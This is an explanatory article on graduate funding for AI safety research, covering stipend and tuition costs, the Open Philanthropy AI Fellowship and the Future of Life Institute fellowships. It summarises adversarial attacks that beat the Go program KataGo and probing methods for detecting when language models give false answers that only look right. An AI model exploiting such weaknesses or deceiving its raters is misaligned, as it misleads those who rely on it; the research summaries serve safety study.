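# PhD fellowships and graduate funding for AI safety research

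## How is a PhD paid for, and why do AI safety funders pay for some?

A PhD fellowship in AI safety pays a doctoral student to research how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, or supports a promising student in the hope that they will go on to do such research. The field includes technical work, such as methods for checking whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended, and governance work on the laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Foundations, charitable funds and governments have paid for doctorates of this kind since 2018. The private funders include Coefficient Giving (a US grantmaker that ran its AI fellowship under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute (a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology). In Britain, public money reaches students through doctoral training centres,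 programmes at one or more universities that admit a group of PhD students each year to work on a shared theme.

A PhD student trains as a researcher by working for several years under a professor, called an advisor (or a supervisor in Britain), and writing a thesis. The main costs are tuition and the student's living expenses, which are covered by a stipend. In computer science, students seldom pay these costs themselves. Whoever does pay often has a say in what the student works on, and much of the argument for safety fellowships rests on that influence.

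### Assistantships, fellowships and employed posts

Most computer science PhD students in the United States are paid through an assistantship. A research assistantship pays the student from a professor's grant for work on the grant's project, while a teaching assistantship pays for running classes and marking. A fellowship is awarded to the student directly and requires no project work in return.

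Of the people who completed US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, 57.7% reported a research assistantship or traineeship as their main source of support, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Another 15.9% reported teaching, 14.9% a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant, and 7.5% their own resources. Full fellowships appear even less common among current students. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*, based on a 2025 survey of North American computing departments, reports that about 1,211 of 18,695 supported doctoral students (6.5%) had full fellowships. Outside funders paid for roughly a third of those. At US departments, universities paid for 99% of teaching assistants, while outside grants paid for about 60% of research assistants.

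The source of funding largely determines who has a claim on a PhD student's time. Research assistants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) receive salaries and tuition remission "for the services they provide", according to MIT's *Financial Aid* page, and the university pays them according to the time they devote to research. The thesis often grows out of the same project, so the arrangement can suit both sides. But a student whose question falls outside every grant in the department has to find a professor willing to stretch a grant to cover it. Teaching assistants can choose their topic more freely but have fewer hours to spend on it. Fellows have the most freedom, although they still need an advisor who agrees to supervise the work. One disadvantage for fellows at MIT is that they fall outside the union bargaining unit that negotiates pay for assistants, as MIT's *AY2027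 Stipend Levels* explains.

In practice, students combine these sources. Full support in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) department covers a monthly stipend, tuition and single-person health insurance for all twelve months. The department's *EECS Guidelines Regarding External Fellowship Awards* (2024) describes combining teaching, research and fellowship money as common, even within a single semester.

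The best-known outside award in the United States is the Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. It pays $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 a year to the university, for three years within a five-year window. The funding is portable, meaning that a fellow who moves to another university can take it along, according to UIC's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*. For 2026–27, NSF offered 2,500 fellowships to a pool of nearly 14,000 applicants across the sciences. Three years does not cover a whole degree, since the median computer science doctoral graduate of 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*.

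British doctorates are shorter, usually three to four years. The main public route is a research council studentship, which students apply for through the university. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, sets the minimum stipend for 2026–27 at £21,805 and the fee level at £5,238 (*Guidance for training grant holders*). In London the minimum stipend is £23,805, according to Prospects' careers guide *Research Council funding*. A student on a studentship is not an employee and does not have to work on a professor's grant, though many studentships come with a set project or theme.

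In much of continental Europe, PhD candidates are employed as staff. In Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, they typically sign a fixed-term contract with a university or research institute, earn a taxed salary and pay little or no tuition. Contracts commonly last three to five years, and most candidates already have a master's degree. The topic is often set in the job advertisement, so a candidate's freedom to choose what to study depends heavily on how broadly the professor defined the position.

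### What five years cost

MIT's 2026–27 rates show what a funder pays when it covers all of a PhD student's costs. The standard doctoral fellowship stipend is $4,397 a month. MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists tuition at $33,360 a term and the student life fee at $210 a term. Health insurance adds $5,148.

MIT's *Cost of attendance* gives a higher tuition figure, $89,775, for students who register for all twelve months. Research students are rarely billed that much, because MIT pays the $23,055 summer charge for research-degree students who register only for thesis work or preparation for it, according to its *Summer 2026 Tuition Subsidy and Internship Rate for Graduate Students* (2026). The budget below therefore counts two terms of tuition. MIT's rates include no allowance for conference travel or computing, so the research line uses the $10,000 a year that the Future of Life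 Institute gives its fellows, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

| Item | One year | Five years at 2026–27 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend, 12 months | $52,764 | $263,820 |
| Tuition, fall and spring | $66,720 | $333,600 |
| Student life fee | $420 | $2,100 |
| Health insurance | $5,148 | $25,740 |
| Research costs | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$135,052** | **$675,260** |

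Prices will presumably rise. If every cost grew by 3% a year, the increase MIT gave its fellows' stipends for 2026–27, the five-year total would be about $717,000. A student who took the median 5.7 years would cost about $770,000 even if prices didn't rise.

MIT's stipend is near the top of the range. The Computing Research Association found that the median full fellowship at US computer science departments paid $34,000 over nine months in 2025–26. Not every funder matches a university's own rate. The Future of Life Institute caps its stipend at $40,000, which would leave an MIT student $12,764 short unless the university or the advisor covered the difference. In Britain, four years of the minimum studentship outside London come to about £108,000 at 2026–27 rates.

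Tuition makes up nearly half of the MIT total, and its price depends on who is paying. *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy Increase* (Barnhart and Shor, 2022) announced that MIT would cover 55% of a research assistant's academic-year tuition. According to an MIT cost sheet for 2024–25, this subsidy does not extend to fellowships, so an outside fellowship pays $66,720 a year towards tuition while a professor's grant pays about $30,000. But the grant also pays overhead, the university's charge on research grants. The same sheet gives MIT's full overhead rate as 59%, which would add about $31,000 on a salary equal to the fellowship stipend. An outside fellowship at MIT may therefore cost its funder roughly what an assistantship costs a professor.

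That balance differs between universities and is shifting. Stanford will pay 75% of research assistants' tuition on eligible grants from 2026–27, up from 55%, according to Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026). The change makes assistantships cheaper for professors but doesn't help a foundation that pays full tuition. Some fellowship funders pay much less than full tuition. NSF's $16,000 allowance leaves more than $50,000 of MIT's tuition uncovered, and Barnhart and Shor committed MIT to covering the rest.

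### The case for dedicated money

The simplest reason for a safety funder to pay for PhDs is to increase the number of people who can do the research. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* page says past fellows have helped strengthen the field's "global talent pipeline", though this is the funder's assessment of its own programme. The argument works only if trained researchers are scarce and the fellowship produces some who would otherwise have gone into other fields.

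A more specific argument for fellowships is that they let students choose their topic. If most research assistants work on outside grants, the topics of those grants shape what a large share of students learn. A field with few grants will train few assistants, however many students are interested in it. A fellowship lets a student work on safety with an advisor who has no safety grant. This matters most for foreign students. Among 2024 graduates in computing, 63.8% of temporary visa holders relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, compared with 48.8% of citizens and permanent residents. Temporary visa holders were also less likely to have had a fellowship.

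The White House science office made a similar argument about science in general in July 2026. It praised NSF's fellowship for supporting people as well as projects, and called for more work to "empower students to choose their universities and principal investigators", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. A student with full funding is free to choose AI safety as a topic, but may get little help with it from a supervisor who has never worked on it.

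Funders also hope to build a community of peers. A student who is the only person in the department working on a problem has nobody nearby to criticise a draft or suggest an experiment. A community helps with this, but providing one does not obviously require paying for a degree. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on how AI systems and people with different aims can cooperate, offers its fellows a research community and budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing (*2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*). Such a package costs far less than $135,000 a year.

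Funders' longest-term hope is that some fellows will become professors. Universities generally expect a doctorate from anyone they hire to supervise doctoral students, and a fellow who joins a faculty can train others for decades with funding from other sources. The benefit comes slowly, since two doctorates of median length, one for the fellow and one for the fellow's first student, take more than eleven years, not counting any time between them.

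One objection to this funding is that strong AI students usually have support already. Assistantships and fellowships were the main support of 88.5% of the 2024 computing graduates, and 87.3% of those in computer science received tuition remission. At leading universities, a fellowship may not raise the student's income. Stanford's centrally run fellowships pay $58,500 in 2026–27, while the minimum for a standard half-time assistantship is $58,460, according to Stanford University's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions*. A safety funder that supports a student there may mostly be freeing up money in a professor's budget. The professor can then hire another student, but that student will work on whatever the grant is for. The award's value to the funder depends on additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the award.

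The figures behind the objection cover only people who finished, so they leave out anyone who never started or who dropped out for lack of money. Most of those graduates also began before 2020. The number of newly admitted computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, and MIT has told its students of "a significant reduction in federal research funding". A strong applicant in 2026 may be less likely to get an assistantship than the 2024 graduates were.

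A PhD student who has funding may still lack funding to work on safety. Existing PhD students qualify for the Future of Life Institute's technical fellowship only if they would not otherwise have money for existential safety research, the institute's term for work on reducing the risk that AI permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. New students, who can still choose their university and advisor, need only plan to do such research. Application numbers don't show how many students need the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, but many of those applicants may already have had a stipend. The objection is therefore strongest against paying a full stipend to a student whose advisor would have supported the same project anyway, and much weaker where no grant covers the topic.

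### The main schemes in late 2026

Applicants have fewer options than a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026 and has given no date for reopening them. Besides the schemes below, some charitable funds make small grants to individual students.

| Scheme and funder | Years | Full or partial funding | Open in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
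| AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 2018–2022 | Full | No |
| PhD fellowships in AI existential safety and US–China AI governance, Future of Life Institute | Fellowships since 2021 | Full for the existential safety award, with a stipend cap | No, paused |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI Foundation | Since 2025 | Partial; in the 2026 round some fellows also received living costs or a top-up, to a limit of $40,000 a year | Yes, until 20 December |
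| AI doctoral training centres, UKRI | Since 2019 | Full, normally at the home fee rate | Depends on the centre |

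## Whom did the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship choose?

Between 2018 and 2022, Open Philanthropy chose 41 PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning and promised them roughly $9 million. Its fellowship was the first of the private schemes in the table above, and it let students work on any topic within AI. Eleven of the 41 described their main topic as alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and seven of those eleven were in the last class.

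### What the fellowship offered

The fellowship covered tuition and fees and gave each fellow a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research costs such as travel and equipment. Full-time PhD students in any country could apply. According to UCSB GradPost, a newsletter for graduate students at UC Santa Barbara, funding in the 2020 round ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so students selected later in their PhD got fewer years. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives the same terms for the previous round. Bergal's (2021) *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning, offered the class of 2022 up to five years of support, with possible renewal.

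Open Philanthropy named the same four criteria in every announcement: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. The first three would suit almost any doctoral award. Only the fourth relates to safety, and a student can have that interest while working on nearly any problem in machine learning. This is broad selection, in which the funder looks for strong AI researchers who care about AI's long-term effects, whatever they are studying. Open Philanthropy didn't explain in the announcements how it weighed the criteria or judged whether an applicant's interest was sincere.

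In its guidance on alignment, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be very important for highly capable AI systems to "robustly try to do what their designers intended", but it did not make alignment research a condition of the award. Fellows had what it called a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which kinds of research were most valuable, and then to act on their conclusions.

Students who already had funding could also apply, and Bergal welcomed them if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. The funder thus accepted that some of its money would replace support from a university or another fellowship. The community was probably the main attraction for these students. In each announcement from 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy said it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests.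 It left this plan out of the 2022 announcement but still described building a community as half the purpose of the fellowship.

### Five classes and some conflicting records

Applications closed in late October, and Open Philanthropy announced its choices the following April or May. The figures below come from its announcements, from *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Where Open Philanthropy gave only a minimum number of applicants, the true acceptance rate is a little lower than the one shown.

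| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount over five years | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 | Below 3.9% |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | Below 4.6% |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | Below 2.7% |
| 2021 | 5 (announced as 4) | 397 | $1,000,000 | 1.3% (1.0% if 4) |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | $1,840,000 | Unknown |

The number of applicants roughly doubled between the second and third rounds, and the fellowship became much harder to win. The most selective year on record was 2021, when about one in eighty applicants succeeded. The 2022 class was the largest, but its announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether that year was less selective.

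The 2021 class probably had five fellows, although the records disagree. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) announces four fellows and $1,000,000 but profiles five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, recorded five fellows and $1,300,000 for the same class. The totals work out to $250,000 and $260,000 per fellow, so the most likely explanation is that a fifth student joined late and Open Philanthropy added the profile without updating the announced figures.

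The records differ by a smaller amount on the first class. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gives $1,135,000, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The lower figure may be older, since the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* also put the total at about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy called all its totals estimates because tuition and exchange rates could change. Depending on which records are right, the five classes cost between $8.6 million and $9.0 million.

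That is about $212,000 per fellow by Open Philanthropy's figures, much less than the $675,000 that five years at MIT would cost at current prices. Five years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition, so the typical fellow can't have been promised all five years. Most fellows had started their degrees before they applied, and only six of the 41 were incoming students (one each in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and three in 2022). Tuition also tended to be lower for fellows at European universities, and the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in the last class.

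The timing of the award limits what it could change. A student already enrolled at Stanford under a particular professor might work on a different problem after winning a fellowship, but would seldom move to another university.

More than half of the fellows were at two universities, the University of California, Berkeley (12) and Stanford (11). MIT and Oxford had four each. The other ten were at Carnegie Mellon, Toronto, New York University, Cambridge and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. One of the ETH students also belonged to a Max Planck institute in Germany.

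Several fellows had impressive records before the funder chose them. Noam Brown, in the 2018 class, had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Also in that class was Chris Maddison, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a founding member of the AlphaGo project, whose program defeated the world's best Go players. In 2019 the funder chose Lydia Liu, who held a Microsoft fellowship, and in 2020 it chose Clare Lyle, who was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship.

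Students like these would almost certainly have finished a PhD without Open Philanthropy. If the fellowship affected them, it did so by changing what they worked on or whom they met, which is harder to see than an additional PhD.

### What the fellows studied

Open Philanthropy published a short description of each fellow's research when it selected them. The table below counts each fellow under one main topic, based only on that description. Alignment includes work on inferring human goals and preferences. Robustness covers systems that keep working on unfamiliar inputs or under deliberate attack, and interpretability covers attempts to understand what happens inside a trained model. Safe reinforcement learning is about machines that learn by trial and error without doing damage while they learn. The last row includes everything else, from learning theory to making models larger or cheaper.

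| Main topic at selection | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Robustness and reliability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairness and social effects | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| General capability, theory and other AI | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
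| **Total** | **7** | **8** | **10** | **5** | **11** | **41** |

The largest group did general AI research. In the 2019 class, Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). The class announced in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) included Cody Coleman, who wanted to cut the cost of producing state-of-the-art models, and Stanislav Fort, who was studying how deep learning works and applying machine learning to X-ray astronomy and quantum computing.

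These choices were consistent with Open Philanthropy's intentions. Catherine, a member of its technical AI staff (probably Catherine Olsson, who helped investigate the 2020 awards), wrote in an online discussion that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". People disagree about whether a safety funder should choose fellows this way.

Seven of the 11 fellows in the 2022 class (64%) worked mainly on alignment, compared with four of the 30 before them (13%). Lauro Langosco described his main interest as building generally intelligent systems that do what their operator wants. Erik Jenner wanted alignment techniques that would still work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Nobody in the first class had written anything like this. If the 11 alignment researchers had been distributed randomly across the five classes, seven or more would have been in the last one about 0.3%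 of the time.

Some fellows could be classified differently, however. Three earlier fellows could belong in the alignment row: Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of whether models share human values; Ethan Perez, who studied how to train systems to answer questions that people can't; and Siddharth Karamcheti, who wanted agents that collaborate with people and act safely. Johannes Treutlein, in the 2022 class, could be moved out of that row because he never used the word alignment, though he wrote about models whose objectives hold up in unfamiliar situations. Moving all four would leave six of 11 fellows in the alignment row in 2022, against seven of 30 earlier. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The 2022 class was probably closer to alignment, but the size of the shift depends on how one reads the descriptions.

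The reason for the shift is less clear. All five fellows whose cost Open Philanthropy shared with the Future of Life Institute fall in the alignment row, compared with two of the other six. Much of the change may therefore reflect which students the institute was also willing to fund, and Open Philanthropy's own preferences may have changed little. Vocabulary may also have contributed, because the term "alignment" was spreading through machine learning in those years. A student who wrote "reliable" in 2018 might have written "aligned" in 2022.

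### Three results by fellows

A few fellows produced work that became well known in AI safety. The three results below are among the most cited and reveal little about the typical fellow, but they show the range of research the award supported and how hard it is to credit a fellowship with a result.

Dan Hendrycks, a second-year student at Berkeley, joined the class of May 2020. That September, Hendrycks, Burns, Basart and colleagues (2020) released a test called *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU). Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which students gathered by hand from practice exams and other free material online, cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A language model reads up to five solved examples from a subject and then a new question with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The option the model assigns the highest probability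 counts as its answer.

The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, scored 43.9%, ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Three smaller versions hardly did better than guessing. Non-specialist crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts answering in their own subjects was about 90%. Because GPT-3 scored so far below the experts, MMLU remained useful for measuring progress for years, and developers routinely reported their scores when they launched a model. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of 2024 the leading models scored around 90%, too close together for the test to rank them. Some of the remaining mistakes were due to errors in the test itself. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample of questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error.

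MMLU appeared during the fellowship, four months after the award, but the project had probably begun earlier, since collecting nearly 16,000 questions takes time. The paper's acknowledgements list an NSF graduate fellowship alongside the Open Philanthropy one, so Hendrycks seems to have been one of the students who had other money, and MMLU might well have existed without the award. It also measures general knowledge and has no particular connection to safety. His *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), a test of moral judgement released a month before MMLU, is closer to the research he had described to the funder.

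Before his award, Adam Gleave had shown that an opponent behaving almost at random could make a trained AI player fail in a simulated contest. He called the opponent's strategy an adversarial policy. When he joined the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy noted that he was already investigating whether systems that play games better than any person had similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, showed that superhuman Go programs did. The paper first appeared in November 2022 and reached its final form in 2023.

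In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The researchers attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had learned largely by playing against itself. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

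The first successful attack exploited a scoring rule. The attacker left scattered stones inside territory that KataGo had effectively won, and KataGo passed too early. Under the computer rules in use, those stones still counted, so KataGo lost. Go players objected that this was a technicality, since people would have removed the hopeless stones before scoring. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained the attacker again.

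This time the attacker found a real weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not otherwise good at Go. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot without help from a computer.

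KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. Some of the defences held up against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. This showed safety researchers that a system can outperform every human on average and still have failures that an opponent can find and repeat. It is uncertain how far this applies to other kinds of AI, because a Go attacker can play millions of practice games against a fixed target.

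The fellowship may have helped Gleave finish the research, but it did not lead him to the topic, because the work was under way when Open Philanthropy chose him. He was in his fifth year of study when he won the award, and the first version came out about seven months later. Under the terms of the 2020 round, his funding would have stopped at the end of that fifth year, although the call for his own class allowed renewals. By November 2022 he had also co-founded FAR AI, a non-profit research group that took part in the work.

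Collin Burns is closer to what Open Philanthropy hoped for from the fellowship. He was about to start at Berkeley when he joined the class of April 2021, and *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues, appeared in December 2022, during his second year. The paper addresses the worry that a language model may give a false answer even when its internal calculations contain the information needed for a true one. A model trained to imitate people will copy their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may learn to give answers that only look right. Burns and his co-authors wanted to read the true answer from the model's internal calculations without using examples labelled as correct or incorrect.

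They took a yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The model processed both versions, and the researchers recorded its internal activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it reads. They rescaled the "yes" and "no" recordings separately, to remove the obvious difference between the two words. Then they trained a probe, a very simple classifier that turns a set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "no" version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

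(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could minimize that term by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. To classify an answer, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and a result above one half means "yes". The sum of the two terms stays the same if true and false are swapped, so the method doesn't determine which is which. In their tests, the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

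Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Prompts designed to make a model answer wrongly lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers by almost ten percentage points, but the probe's accuracy held steady. This suggested that the model's internal state could represent the truth even when its output was wrong.

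*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues, 2023) later weakened that interpretation by proving that many features besides truth satisfy the same two conditions. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, and the probe often learned to detect which word was there. A low score on the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the model's knowledge. Researchers still try to detect false answers from activations, but most now check their probes against examples where they know the truth.

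This is the only one of the three projects that clearly ran entirely within the funded period. But before the funder gave him any money, Burns had told it that he wanted to make AI systems trustworthy and aligned with human values, and he had already worked with Hendrycks on MMLU.

### Why no class followed 2022

Open Philanthropy made its last AI Fellowship awards in April 2022. In November 2025, its grant list showed five classes of fellows and none later. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a reason for stopping.

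The funder was more open about closing some of its other programmes. The page for Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* now has a notice that the programme has ended and suggests another source of funding. Applications for its *Century Fellowship*, which supported people early in their careers, closed in September 2023, and the funder linked to a note on the closure.

Two explanations for the end of the AI fellowship are plausible, though neither has direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute had started its own PhD fellowships in 2021, so Open Philanthropy may have seen less need for a second scheme. A change of staff may also explain it, since Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey as an investigator for every class from 2018 to 2021 but named nobody for 2022.

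Some fellows may still be receiving funding. Three members of the last class were due to begin their doctorates in 2022, and a student who started that autumn would finish the fifth year in the summer of 2027.

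## How do the Future of Life Institute's fellowships work?

The Future of Life Institute opened its first PhD fellowships in September 2021. It selects more strictly than Open Philanthropy did, because applicants' research must fit its written definition of AI existential safety and an advisor must agree to support that work. Since 2022 the institute has named 17 technical PhD fellows, four postdoctoral fellows and five PhD fellows in US–China AI governance. New technical fellows agree to give away half their pay if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic soon after the fellowship.

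The money came from a gift of cryptocurrency. In June 2021 the institute announced a $25 million programme of grants for reducing existential risk, according to Gilgallon's *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (2021). It credited Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and the community around a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu. The whole gift was worth about $660 million, according to a March 2024 Politico article cited in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, so the programme's $25 million was less than 4% of it.

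The Future of Life Institute planned to use the programme to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants and people through Buterin Fellowships. The fellowships might start with summer programmes for high school students. The PhD and postdoctoral fellowships opened that September. At first the PhD award was only for students starting in 2022, according to *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. By early October the institute had opened it to existing PhD students who had no other funding for such work. Applicants could come from any country and study in any country (Gilgallon, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, 2021).

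### From research plan to payment

The most recent round closed on 21 November 2025. The institute no longer shows the full instructions on its website, but Granted AI, a commercial grants directory, has a copy in *FLI AI Safety Grants*. Applicants sent a CV, a research statement and the names of up to three referees. The referees wrote letters and answered a short questionnaire about the applicant.

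The research statement could run to three pages, not counting references. Applicants had to explain why existential safety interested them, set out the technical details of their proposed research and argue that it would reduce the risk from advanced AI. Existing PhD students also had to explain why their current funding didn't allow such work, and say whether the fellowship would let them continue it or switch to it. This is a direct attempt to fund work that would otherwise go unfunded, but the institute must largely rely on the applicants' own accounts, and students whose advisors would have found the money have little reason to say so.

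The institute interviewed shortlisted applicants and refunded their application fees for up to five PhD programmes. US departments often charge around $100 per application, so the refund might be worth $500. This is far less than the fellowship, but shortlisted applicants who don't win a fellowship also get the refund, and it may lead students with little money to apply to more universities.

The institute promised to make fellowship offers by the end of March 2026. American universities generally give applicants until 15 April to accept a place, so a successful applicant could know about the fellowship before choosing a university. Fellows still had to be admitted to a PhD programme in the usual way.

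Next, the advisor had to confirm to the institute that they would support the student's existential safety research. Students with several advisors needed a confirmation from each. First-year students needed only one willing professor, because some departments have new students try several research groups before joining one. A fellow who changed advisors needed a new confirmation to keep the money. The rule gives professors a veto over an otherwise portable award. Its effect on students' choices depends on how many professors are willing to sign.

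The fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, as well as the stipend and research allowance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The $40,000 stipend applies in the United States, Britain and Canada. In earlier rounds, the institute adjusted the stipend to local conditions for universities elsewhere, as Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, wrote in a call for applicants to the second. The amounts have not changed since 2021, so inflation has reduced their value.

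Fellows keep their funding by remaining eligible, which they show each summer in a progress report of about one page. *Welcome to Apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* gives 1 July as the report's deadline for the 2024 round. The institute also expects fellows to attend annual workshops. One page a year is light supervision for an award this large. The institute could probably tell from the report if a fellow had left the field, but it would struggle to tell whether a project had drifted from safety towards ordinary machine learning.

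### The postdoctoral and US–China awards

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* are for researchers who have finished a PhD but do not yet hold a permanent university post. They offer an annual stipend of $80,000 and $10,000 a year for research costs, for work that meets the same definition of existential safety. Funding can last up to three years, according to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, and the institute renews it annually, according to Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. Three years of funding would total $270,000, slightly more than the $250,000 in stipend and research money that a PhD fellow receives over five years.

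Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor, normally a professor at the university where they want to work. According to Harvard University's guidance for its researchers, *Future of Life Institute*, the mentor must commit in writing to support the applicant's existential safety research if the applicant wins the award. In the 2024 round, the mentor also had to make sure that the fellow had office space and was welcomed into the local research community. PhD applicants can look for an advisor after applying, but postdoctoral applicants must find a mentor first, which is easier for those who already know professors in the field.

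The postdoctoral scheme has stayed very small. The institute lists one fellow from 2022, one from 2023 and two from 2024. It took applications until 5 January 2026 but has not listed a fellow from that round.

The third award is for doctoral research on how the United States and China could reduce the risks of their competition in AI. Its financial terms match those of the technical PhD fellowship, including the refunds for shortlisted applicants. *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* lists priorities that include the political conditions for cooperation, the features of AI that make agreements harder, and the design of treaties, standards or new institutions. It also suggests drawing lessons from other technologies. The institute cites research on nuclear safety that found contacts between scientists influenced whether the United States shared protective technology with its rivals. It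 also cites an argument that arms control for military AI will be difficult because military and civilian systems look alike.

The institute named three governance fellows in 2025 and two in 2026. Four of the five are at European universities (Oxford, Cambridge, King's College London and the University of Southern Denmark), and the fifth is at Johns Hopkins in the United States. Chinese universities were eligible in principle if governance fellows, like technical fellows, can be based at universities worldwide, but none has a fellow.

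### Seventeen technical PhD fellows

In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 15 winners of its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. It has since added a class of 2026 with three members. Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart are new to the list. The third, Yawen Duan, was previously listed as a 2023 fellow at Cambridge and is now listed as a 2026 fellow at Oxford. Duan may have postponed the award or won a second one, and the institute doesn't say which.

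| Class | August 2026 list | Current list | Universities on the current list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 8 | Berkeley (4), MIT, ETH Zurich, Cambridge, Toronto |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | Stanford, Oxford |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | Berkeley, Stanford |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | Oxford (2), Washington |
| **Total** | **15** | **17** | |

Zhijing Jin, listed under Toronto, held the fellowship as a student in Germany and Switzerland and is now an assistant professor. Six of the 17 fellows are at Berkeley, which also had the most Open Philanthropy fellows.

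Nearly half of the fellows came in the first year. The institute has not published the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether later classes were small because few people qualified or because the institute chose to fund fewer. Buterin's gift probably didn't limit the number of fellows, since five years of stipend and research money for all 17 at the American rate would total $4.25 million before tuition.

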